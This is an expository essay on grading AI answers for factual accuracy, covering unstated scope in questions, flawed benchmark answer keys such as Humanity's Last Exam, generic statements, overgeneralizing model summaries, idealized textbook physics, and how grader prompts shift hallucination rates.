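
Here $s_q$ is the scope that the question sets. If someone asks about Manhattan and the chatbot replies "You can turn right on red", the claim fails, even though it is true in California. Grading against the question's scope usually fits what the person asking needs, but it only works if the question sets a scope, and many don't.

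*AmbigQA*, by Sewon Min and colleagues (2020), reported that more than half of the questions in a widely used collection of real Google searches were ambiguous. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two good answers: 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the general release. The *AmbigQA* task is to find every plausible answer and, for each one, rewrite the question so that only that answer fits. *SituatedQA*, by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2021), estimated that about one in six questions in the same collection had answers that depended on time or place. Its solution was to attach a date or location to the question. Without a date, an answer key goes stale, and the grader starts marking the latest answer wrong.

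Accepting a claim if any reasonable scope makes it true avoids penalizing a model that understood an ambiguous question differently from the person who wrote the answer key. It would also pass all five claims in the table. Unless the designer rules out past dates, a chatbot could still say that the UK is in the European Union and be marked correct, because that was once true. Fewer claims can fail as the designer accepts more scopes. *AmbigQA* limits this leniency by tying each answer to its own version of the question.

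Requiring the answer to state its scope would fail all five. That seems right for aspirin, but the same rule would fail "Water boils at 100 °C" in a reply to a child. The rule also has no natural stopping point, since "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" still omits the condition that the water is pure. If the rule is loosely written, models can also satisfy it with vague qualifiers. "In some jurisdictions, you can turn right on red" is true, but a driver in Manhattan can't tell from it whether the turn is legal there.

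For the same five sentences without any questions, the hallucination rate is therefore 0% under one policy and 100% under another.

### Evidence with the wrong scope

Even when the question sets the scope, the grader has to notice when the evidence is about something else. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested how well language models do this. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a definite scope and an option for "insufficient information". One group asks for a US state's basic minimum wage on a given date. For each question they prepared three short pieces of context, which would look like this for California on 1 January 2015:

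- Correct: the minimum wage on 1 January 2015 was $9.
- True but out of scope: the minimum wage on 1 January 2016 was $10.
- False: the minimum wage on 1 January 2015 was $10.

Both misleading sentences point to the same wrong answer, $10, so the researchers could compare their effects directly. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without context.

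| Context the model saw | Chose the wrong answer it pointed to |
|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but out of scope, plus the correct sentence | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct sentence | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo-2-13B, raises the average considerably, to 29.3%. It chose the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate also seems to depend on the type of mismatch. It was 7.6% for questions about place from *SituatedQA*, but 73.6% for questions about people or things that share a name.

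For 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues also gave the models a task much closer to a grader's, in which they only had to decide whether a sentence applied to the question. The models recognized 62.4% of the out-of-scope sentences as not applicable, although all of them stated their scope. In 20.3% of the cases where a model judged a sentence inapplicable, it had still followed that sentence to the wrong answer.

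Telling the models to use only applicable context, and to abstain if there was none, cut the wrong answers caused by out-of-scope sentences from 29.3% to 15.1%. But the models abstained 77.9% of the time, as instructed, and their correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Their accuracy when they saw only the correct sentence also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%. A grader with a similar instruction might mark more true claims as unsupported. Providing evidence with the right scope worked far better, since adding the correct sentence almost eliminated the errors. These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off or absent, so today's best graders may well do better.

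Numbers are especially easy to attach to the wrong thing. Smink's Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (2026), calls this a scoping error. In one example, a source says that Democrats sponsored 16% of the bills the House had passed, and the model concludes that only 16% of the Democrats' bills were substantive. In another, the model uses Lagos's 2021 revenue to check a claim that the city raised 700 million naira a month in 1999.

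A human annotator read 79 reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before its answer) from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Scoping errors appeared in 17 of the 38 traces that checked a claim and in 11 of the 41 that answered a question about a financial document. They contributed to a wrong result in 6 of the 17 and 9 of the 11. These rates are rough because they come from one annotator and one small model.

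In the same thesis, Smink had a larger model look for scoping errors in 2,495 fact-checking traces and gave it the correct verdicts. The model flagged scoping errors in 42% of the traces that had reached a wrong verdict and in 5% of those that had reached the right one. The annotator had found them about equally often in both groups, in 9 of 19 and 8 of 19. Access to the correct verdicts apparently led the model to look for mistakes mainly in the traces that had reached a wrong one. Designers can reduce this risk by having the grader check scope before they show it the reference answer.

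### The rarest noble gas

Sometimes the answer key depends on an unstated scope. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its rules require questions to be precise and unambiguous (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, element 118, which physicists first produced that year.

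FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, objected. Researchers have made only about five atoms of oganesson. Theory predicts it would be a solid, and some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble. Papers that list the Earth's noble gases, including papers from 2002, leave it out.

Most of these objections concern definitions the question didn't give. If "noble gas" means any element in the last column of the periodic table, and "terrestrial matter" includes whatever is inside a laboratory, oganesson is a defensible answer. If the question is about gases that occur in nature, the answer is radon. The date doesn't settle which reading is right, because an atom of oganesson lasts less than a millisecond, so there was none on Earth for practically all of 2002.

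The question leaves the definition open, so its scope can't decide between "radon" and "oganesson". A grader who accepts any reasonable scope would pass both, but one who requires a stated scope would pass "radon, counting only gases that occur naturally" and fail "oganesson" alone, even though that is the answer in the key.

In 2025, FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. In September 2025, the exam's organizers reported their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough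 to flag a question, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how much disagreement each review required.

The way the organizers selected questions probably made matters worse. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, and a question with an eccentric answer key passes that test easily, because models give the usual answer. Suppose a share *b* of the submissions have a bad key, all of which the models "fail", and the models correctly answer a share *a* of the rest. After the filter, the share with a bad key is

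$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-a)}$$

With invented values of 5% for *b* and 80% for *a*, the result is 21%, four times the original share. Reviewers could have caught these questions, but their instructions didn't require them to fully verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), still describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

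In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revisions concerned scope, and some corrected explanations rather than answers. Missing assumptions were one of five kinds of fault they recorded in the questions themselves. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain could come from the review method, because the reviewers used models' answers as one of their checks.

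They require a sound question to state any assumption needed to solve it, unless that assumption is standard in the field. This is a useful compromise between the policies above. A chemistry question needn't define "noble gas" if chemists agree on what the term covers, but it must if the answer depends on a case they dispute.

### Why "birds fly" survives penguins

Philosophers have shown that no fixed percentage determines whether a generic such as "birds fly" is true. A grader therefore can't rely on a rule such as counting a generic as true if it holds for more than half of the group.

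Setting a minimum percentage of a group that must fit a generalization doesn't separate the true generalizations from the false ones. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is false, but only adult females lay eggs, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Any minimum low enough to accept the first sentence therefore also accepts the second. A high minimum doesn't work either, because "books are paperbacks" sounds false although most books are paperbacks, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true although fewer than one in a hundred do.

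Sarah-Jane Leslie, who made such examples well known in "Generics: Cognition and Acquisition" (2008), thinks that generics express a basic way of generalizing that children use before they master words like "most". People readily accept a generic about a characteristic feature of a kind, such as how an animal reproduces, or about a dangerous feature, even if it is rare. For other features, they want it to hold for most members. The type of exception also matters. Male ducks count against "ducks are female" because they have another sex, but they don't count against "ducks lay eggs" because they have no other way of producing young.

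Ariel Cohen, in *Think Generic!* (1999), keeps the idea of a majority but changes who gets counted. Let *A* be the set of relevant alternatives to the property *F*, including *F* itself. Then "*K*s are *F*" is true if

$$P(F \mid K \text{ and } A) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For egg-laying, the alternatives are ways of producing young, such as laying eggs or giving birth. Males and ducklings do neither, so they are not counted, and all the remaining ducks lay eggs. The alternatives for "ducks are female" are the two sexes, so every duck is counted, and females are not a clear majority. Cohen allows a second, comparative reading for cases like the mosquitoes, which are more likely than other insects to carry the virus.

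He adds that the majority must hold in every relevant subgroup. Most Israelis live on the coastal plain, but "Israelis live on the coastal plain" sounds wrong because no one in the country's other regions does. This condition is the most useful part of the theory for a grader, because a generic about a medicine may hold for most patients but fail for a subgroup that includes the person asking, such as pregnant women.

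Neither theory provides a number for an answer key. Cohen always sets the threshold at one half, but the grader still has to decide which alternatives and subgroups are relevant.

### Summaries that widen a finding

Generics cause more trouble when they replace something more specific. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways of widening a result:

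- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some of the patients becomes one about patients in general
- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment was effective" becomes "the treatment is effective"
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Overall, the odds that a text contained such a broad conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries as for the original abstracts. The odds were 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same research for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

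Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies did not make its summaries less likely to contain a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 65 of the summaries written from a plain request and 80 of those written with the instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes its output least random, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different now.

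These figures measure reference faithfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were true, and they point out that generics are often warranted and make science easier to understand. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" goes beyond the result of any single trial, but many trials together support it. A summary that reports one small trial this way is unfaithful to the trial even though the sentence is true.

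The harm a generic does depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

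Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did. The two models rated them higher still, although the researchers had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings. A scientist may therefore write a generic with a narrow group in mind, and readers may take it to describe nearly everyone.

That is also a concern for automatic grading. A model that interprets "the drug reduces pain" as a broad, well-supported statement may pass a summary that applies one trial's result to everyone. Or it may fail a harmless generic by interpreting it as a claim about "all". The study had models rate single sentences without comparing them with a source, so it doesn't show which mistake is more common.

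### Tolerating generics without hiding overgeneralization

A grader that passes every generic people ordinarily accept correctly passes "metals are solid at room temperature". But a model could then leave the population out of every study summary without raising its hallucination rate. A grader that reads every generic as "all" fails overgeneralized findings, but it also fails "birds fly", and models learn to write "most birds fly" and "nearly all metals are solid".

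Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found in 2010 that people accept generics on fairly weak evidence, yet assume a new generic applies to almost the whole group. Popular acceptance alone is therefore a poor test of a generic's factuality, since even one that everyone accepts can give a reader a false belief about how far it applies.

It seems better to grade generics differently depending on whether they report a specific source or state general knowledge. A claim that reports a particular study, law or document should cover no more than that source does. If a claim states general knowledge, the grader can ignore exceptions that have no bearing on the question. For example, the grader can ignore flightless birds when "Birds fly" answers a question about why birds have wings, but not when the question is whether a penguin can fly.

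### A decision procedure

The following steps combine the policies and apply to claims whose missing condition holds somewhere in practice. Textbook laws that hold only under ideal conditions need separate treatment.

1. Collect every scope that the question or the full answer provides, including the date of the conversation. The full answer matters because splitting may have removed a qualifier from the claim.
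2. If the claim reports a source, check that it covers no more than the source.
3. List the scopes that remain open, but only those that could apply to the person asking and would change the verdict. Where a field has a standard convention, use it.
4. Find evidence for each of these scopes, and reject evidence about a different date, place or group.
5. Pass the claim if it is true for every open scope, and fail it if it is false for every one. If the verdict varies and the answer doesn't say what it depends on, record a missing scope, separately from false claims.

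If evidence is lacking for the relevant scope, the claim is unsupported. The table applies the steps to one medical claim, taken from the study of how people read generics, and one legal claim. The questions are invented.

| Claim | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events. | I'm 60 and had a heart attack last year. Why am I on a statin? | True |
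| Same | I'm 80 and have never had heart disease. Would starting a statin protect me? | Unsupported: in 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence for people of 76 and over in this position |
| Same | What did this trial in men under 70 find? | Unfaithful: wider than the trial |
| California's minimum wage is $16.90 an hour. | What is the state's basic rate in 2026? | True |
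| Same | What was it on 1 January 2015? | False: it was $9 |
| Same | I work for a national burger chain in Los Angeles. What is the least they can pay me? | False: large fast-food chains have had to pay at least $20 since April 2024 |
| Same | What's the least my employer in California can pay me? | Missing scope: it depends on the city and the industry |

Listing the open scopes takes the most judgment, and two graders could easily produce different lists. For a benchmark with fixed questions, the designer can write the list into the answer key, as Haas and colleagues did with numeric ranges. The key for the last question would then give the basic rate and require answers to mention the higher local and industry rates.

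## Grading idealized and textbook statements

As a claim about a classroom, "All objects fall at the same rate" is false, because air slows some objects more than others. A grader can't fix this by finding a place where the sentence is true, as they could with "You can turn right on red." If a chatbot gives a student this textbook sentence, the grader has to decide whether to count it as an error.

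### Leaving something out on purpose

Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two things that people often run together. An approximation describes the real system inexactly. An idealization brings in a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one. His example is a body that falls from rest through a medium with weak resistance. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the resistance, its speed after a time *t* is

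$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \dots$$

Soon after release, the first term alone is nearly right, so *v* = *gt* approximates the real fall. Norton gets an idealization by imagining the same body falling in a vacuum, where *v* = *gt* is exactly true. Anyone who uses the vacuum to describe the real fall knowingly makes the false assumption that nothing resists the body.

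The distinction matters to a grader because other properties of the imaginary system may not match those of the real one. If *k* is 0.1 per second, an invented value, the simple formula overstates the speed by 5% after one second and by 58% after ten. The body in the vacuum keeps gaining speed as it falls, while the real one levels off at *g*/*k*, or 98 m/s. A student who has learned *v* = *gt* could conclude that a skydiver never stops speeding up, and a grader who only checked whether the early speeds were within a tolerance would miss that error. *The spacetime/matter-dichotomy in the early universe* (2026) repeats Norton's warning that it is easy to mistake exact features of the idealized system for features of the real one.

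Whether an idealization is acceptable also depends on the question. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not if we want to know whether they float.

Some textbook statements don't describe any ideal system. "A colony of bacteria grows exponentially" is inexact because the formula almost never gives a whole number of bacteria, and it fits better as the colony gets larger. But no ideal colony makes it exactly true, since for an infinite colony, as Norton points out, the law reduces to infinity equals infinity. A grader can't defend such a statement as true in the model, so the grader needs to allow a tolerance, as with a rounded number.

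### The same sentence at 10° and at 60°

"A pendulum's swing takes the same time however wide it is" relies on two idealizations. The first is the simple pendulum of physics, which *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (Villarino, 2012) describes as a point-sized weight on a massless rigid rod, with no friction or air. Even this pendulum takes longer over wider swings, because gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to the sine of its angle from the vertical. The textbook rule follows only with a second idealization, which replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. This overstates the pull by 0.5% at 10° and by 21% at 60°.

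If *l* is the pendulum's length and *θ* the widest angle it reaches on either side, the time for one swing there and back is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072} + \dots\right)$$

The textbook rule for a pendulum's period keeps only the first term of the series, 1. The remaining terms add 0.19% to the period at 10° and 7.3% at 60°, where the *θ*² term alone adds 6.9%. For ten swings of a one-metre pendulum, the rule gives 20.06 seconds, while the full series gives 20.10 seconds at 10° and 21.53 at 60°. A student with a stopwatch would miss the 0.04-second difference at 10° but could easily notice the 1.5-second difference at 60°.

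A designer can use the *θ*² term to turn an error tolerance into a maximum angle. For a fractional error of at most *ε*, the rule is accurate enough up to about 4√*ε* radians, which is 7° for an error of 0.1% and 16° for 0.5%. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* gives the same limits.

The textbook statement that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its amplitude is misleading for someone repairing a clock, even at angles where a student would never measure the error. Villarino gives the example of a pendulum that beats seconds while swinging through 6° in total, 3° to either side. If the total widens to 8°, the pendulum loses about 11.5 seconds a day.

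### Whether the laws themselves are true

Nancy Cartwright gave the strictest verdict on idealized statements in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She wrote that fundamental laws "are true only of objects in the model" (quoted in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, 2025). Her best-known example is Newton's law of gravitation. As a statement of the force between any two bodies, it is false of charged bodies, because their charges also affect the force. Restricting it to bodies on which only gravity acts would make it true, but it would then describe hardly anything. Cartwright contrasts such laws with phenomenological laws, which describe what actual things do and may well be true of them.

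A grader who followed Cartwright would pass a report of how long a particular pendulum took to swing, but would fail the pendulum law if a chatbot presented it as a description of real objects. Both idealized statements in the ten-statement answer to the school student would fail, adding 20 percentage points to its hallucination rate. Cartwright doesn't want physicists to give up their laws, which she thinks explain a great deal. But a benchmark built on her view would count many statements in a good physics textbook as hallucinations, and few people want a hallucination rate to include those.

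Catherine Elgin, in "True Enough" (2004), accepts that idealizations are false but argues that some falsehoods belong in a good understanding of a subject. No gas has the sizeless, non-interacting molecules of the ideal gas model, but the model helps us understand how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that idealizations are everywhere in science and that scientists often don't plan to remove them, because these idealizations reveal causal patterns that the full detail would hide.

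On either view, a grader could mark the statement false and record separately whether it helps the person understand. The second grade is hard to give because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The false explanation "It's hot in summer because the Earth is closer to the Sun", for example, feels at least as clear as the correct one. If a designer added the two grades, the total would no longer measure factuality.

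Graders can still score idealized statements for truth by using Michael Strevens's account, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes as the standard view. On this account, an idealization is harmless when it distorts only details that make no difference to what the model explains. "Ignore the air" then implies that the air makes no difference in the case at hand, which a grader can check. Air makes almost no difference to how two steel balls fall from a desk, but it greatly affects how a sheet of paper falls.

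This works best when the false assumption concerns a single detail. A physicist, for example, can add air resistance to a model of falling and see what changes. *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki, 2019) mentions *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory. An economist who removes perfect rationality may have no model left to compare with the original.

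Philosophers use "de-idealization" to mean restoring a factor that an idealization leaves out. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) illustrates it with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which ignores relativity. More realistic relativistic models give similar results, which justifies using the simpler one. The paper also cites John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Graders can apply this principle to conclusions. "Making the weight heavier barely changes a pendulum's timing" is still true once friction and air resistance are included, but "A pendulum never stops swinging" is false because they eventually stop it.

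Some philosophers object that de-idealization is too demanding, since scientists often idealize because they can't solve the realistic problem. A grader who has no realistic calculation can sometimes use a measurement instead.

### "Other things being equal"

Another way to defend a textbook law is to read it as including the unstated clause "other things being equal." A feather that falls more slowly than a stone is then no counterexample to the law that all objects fall at the same rate, because air slows the feather more. Read this way, the law is true, and the grader can pass it.

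The usual objection to the clause "other things being equal" is that it may make the law trivial. Unless somebody specifies the other things, "Objects fall at the same rate, other things being equal" may be true no matter how objects fall. A grader who added the clause freely could also pass "Copper bracelets cure arthritis", since the patients who stay ill always differ in some way from those who recover.

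In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a safeguard for laws that hold "other things being equal", requiring every exception to have an independent cause, meaning one that also explains something else. Air resistance qualifies because it also explains how parachutes work. But John Earman and John Roberts replied in 1999 that this safeguard allows absurd laws, such as "All spherical things conduct electricity, other things being equal." Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, as a glass marble does, its molecular structure explains why, and that structure also explains many of its other properties.

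A designer can avoid the problem by listing the excluded factors in the answer key before any model answers. If the key excludes air resistance, a grader can accept the statement that all objects fall at the same rate, even though a feather falls more slowly than a stone in air. The grader would still mark a chatbot wrong for writing that heavy stones fall faster than light ones on the Moon, because there is no air there to cause a difference.

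### Measuring closeness to the truth

If idealizations are false but close to the truth, one could try to grade how close they are, which philosophers call their truthlikeness. In the 1960s, Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that this definition never ranks one false theory above another, so it would not rank the frictionless pendulum above a wild guess that is also false.

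Tichý suggested counting the basic facts that a description gets wrong. Miller objected that the count depends on the language. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy, and another predicted cold, dry and still. Miller introduces two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

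| Forecast | In terms of hot, rainy, windy | Errors | In terms of hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes, yes, yes | – | yes, yes, yes | – |
| Cold, rainy, windy | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Both vocabularies can describe all the same weather, but the forecasts rank in opposite orders under them. A claim-level hallucination rate has the same weakness because it counts errors in much the same way. The first forecaster's rate is 33% or 100%, depending on which vocabulary the splitter uses to write the claims.

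The natural reply is that nobody describes weather as "Arizonan", and that some vocabularies fit the world better than others. A designer can also choose the quantities in advance. For the pendulum, the obvious choice is the time a swing takes. It is much less clear which facts to count for "Electrons orbit the nucleus like planets". Even a good measure of closeness wouldn't account for the purpose of the question. An error of 0.01% is tiny, but it makes a clock gain or lose about nine seconds a day.

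### Truth within a presumed model

People often leave out the words that would make a sentence true. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false of the real London, but David Lewis argued in "Truth in Fiction" (1978) that listeners can supply "in the stories". A grader can similarly supply "in the model without air". If *M* is the model that the speaker and listener presume, the claim *c* passes when

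$$M \models c$$

which means here that *c* follows from the model's assumptions. This is the right rule for many exam questions. "Ignoring air resistance, how long does a stone take to fall 20 m?" has the answer 2.0 seconds, and a student who calculated the drag would be answering a different question.

The grader has to pick the right model. The claim that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on how wide it swings follows from the simple pendulum model only with the small-angle approximation, which replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. Assuming no friction or air resistance is not enough.

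Any false statement is true in some model, so a grader also needs a reason for presuming a particular model. "Leos are born leaders," for example, follows from astrology. That claim would fail under *TruthfulQA*'s standard of literal truth, but so would a textbook claim about a frictionless pendulum. A good reason to treat physics differently is that its models give results that hold for real objects within a known margin, whereas astrology's do not. If someone asks what astrologers believe about Leos, the question sets astrology as the framework.

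OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, requires factual claims about the world to be correct. It allows untrue statements where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, such as in creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning. The answer to a question that begins "Ignoring air resistance" fits that exception well, but "All objects fall at the same rate", stated without that condition, fits it less well. A student who asks for facts probably expects them to be true.

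Under OpenAI's rules, a model also lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Knowing about air resistance would change very little for a student comparing two steel balls, but a great deal for one asking about feathers. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

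The 2025 version includes an example of simplifying for a beginner, who wants the gist of how two apps agree on a secret key without hard mathematics. In the reply that OpenAI approves, each app combines a private random number with public values, and both arrive at the same secret without sending it. The reply doesn't mention that this basic exchange can't confirm who is at the other end, so an attacker in the middle could agree on a separate key with each app and read everything. Someone about to build a messaging app would need to know this, though someone who only wants the general idea probably wouldn't.

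### Simplification or misconception

Simplifications and misconceptions are both false, but they differ in the conclusions people draw from them.

| Statement | A conclusion that holds | A conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| All objects fall at the same rate. | A full suitcase and an empty one land almost together if they fall off a table. | A sheet of paper lands with them. |
| Electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. | Nearly all of an atom's mass is at its centre. | Each electron follows a definite path. |
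| Without selection, mutation or migration, a gene variant stays equally common. | In a population of millions, it will be about as common in the next generation. | A rare variant is safe in a herd of 20. |
| It is summer when the Earth is closest to the Sun. | None that helps with the seasons | Europe and Australia have summer at the same time. |

The statement about genes assumes an infinitely large population. Suppose one of the 40 copies of a gene in a herd of 20 animals carries a rare variant, and the next generation's 40 copies are random draws from these. The chance that no draw picks the variant, so that it vanishes in a single generation, is (39/40)⁴⁰, or about 36%. The statement would badly mislead a conservationist who relied on it, but not a student learning what selection does.

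The sentence about summer is a misconception because it leads to a false conclusion. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, and correcting the distance wouldn't fix the explanation, because the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The pendulum rule, by contrast, is the first term of a better formula, and adding the next terms makes it more accurate. The planetary atom is between these two cases. Bohr's version gives nearly the right energies for hydrogen, but the quantum theory that replaced it has no such orbits.

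A grader who allows no idealization could pass a misconception and fail its correction. "All objects fall at the same rate" is supposed to correct the misconception that heavier objects fall faster. But in air, the heavier of two balls of the same size does fall faster, because the same drag slows it less. These grades would be right if a student asked about two balls dropped from a roof, but not if the student asked how gravity works.

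### Simplified medical text

Research on grading simplified text has concentrated on medicine, where writers often explain studies to patients. A plain-language summary leaves things out and adds explanations. If a summary of a trial adds that statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, the sentence is true and helpful but may be unfaithful to the trial's abstract.

*PlainQAFact* (2025) presents a metric that sorts a summary's sentences before scoring them. A language model trained on labelled examples classifies each sentence as simplifying the source abstract or adding an explanation. The system then retrieves medical knowledge from outside the abstract and scores the summary by generating questions about its content and comparing the answers with the evidence. True explanations can therefore pass even if they aren't in the abstract.

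Other studies suggest that simplified text is hard to grade. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj et al., 2022) sorted errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions. It found that errors often appeared in both the reference texts of standard datasets and models' output, and that existing metrics missed them. In *FactPICO* (Joseph et al., 2024), experts assessed 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials, including the explanations that models had added. Existing metrics agreed poorly with the experts on individual summaries.

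None of these schemes identifies idealizations. *PlainQAFact*'s two categories show where a sentence's content came from, and sentences in either category can be idealized. "Antibodies fit a virus as a key fits a lock" would be classified as an added explanation. A search would find many pages that make the same comparison, although real antibodies and their targets can change shape as they bind. In physics, an introductory page may support "All objects fall at the same rate" word for word, while a page on aerodynamics contradicts it, so the verdict may depend on which page the search returns.

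No public benchmark seems to label idealizations directly. To build one, a designer could pair each textbook statement with two questions, one where the idealization is harmless and one where it is misleading. A grader who gives the statement the same verdict in both cases is ignoring the question.

### A test for the grader

The grader should first check whether the question or the full answer sets a model, for instance with "ignoring air resistance" or "for small swings". If so, the claim passes if it follows from that model and fails otherwise. An answer about parachutes that ignores the air is useless because it isn't relevant, but that doesn't make the claim false.

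If nobody has stated a model, the grader should treat the statement as a claim about the real system. Let *T* be the largest error acceptable for the question, as with rounded numbers. The claim passes if its error is no larger than *T* and the person asking wouldn't draw a false conclusion that matters to the question. The grader has to check both, because a formula can give accurate figures and still lead the person to think that a falling body never stops speeding up. The grader should also consider what the person already knows, since a physics student who expects textbook problems to leave out air resistance is less likely to be misled than someone new to the subject.

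The questions below are invented.

| Claim | Question | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pendulum's swing takes the same time however wide it is. | In the small-angle model, does the width matter? | The question sets the model. | Pass |
| Same | I'm timing ten swings with a stopwatch, starting at 10°. Does it matter that they get narrower? | The difference is at most 0.04 seconds in 20. | Pass |
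| Same | Will I get the same time if I start at 60° instead? | Ten swings at 60° take about 1.4 seconds longer. | Fail |
| Same | My clock's pendulum now swings through 8° instead of 6°. Will the clock still keep time? | It will lose about 11.5 seconds a day. | Fail |
| All objects fall at the same rate. | Would a hammer and a feather land together on the Moon? | There is practically no air on the Moon. | Pass |
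| Same | Will my book and a sheet of paper land together if I drop them here? | The student would wrongly conclude that they will. | Fail |

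## Writing the grader's instructions and verdict labels

A rule for rounded numbers, unstated scope or textbook physics affects scores only if the grader follows it. When the written instructions don't cover a case, a model grader still returns a verdict, so its default becomes a scoring rule that nobody chose.

### The same answers at 13% and at 99%

Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, measured how much graders can differ. They took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from *TruthfulQA*, the trivia set TriviaQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three small open-weight models answered every question. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the short reference answer didn't settle a detail.

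Seven language models then graded the answers under two prompts. Under the prompt for reference faithfulness, true details fail if they are missing from the reference. The prompt for factual correctness allows such details.

The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and barred graders from using outside knowledge. The correctness prompt included an instruction not to treat a missing detail as a contradicted one, and a few yes-or-no questions for graders to answer. Vague answers and refusals pass under this prompt unless they contradict the reference or contain a specific false detail.

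The human annotator marked 51.0% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated. The models graded the same 300 answers as follows.

| Grader | Marked as hallucinated, faithfulness prompt | Marked as hallucinated, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% |
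| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 passed only 3 of the 147 answers that the annotator considered free of hallucination. It may still have followed its instructions correctly, because most references are a few words long and almost any full sentence adds something they don't support. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show whether 99% is too high by that standard.

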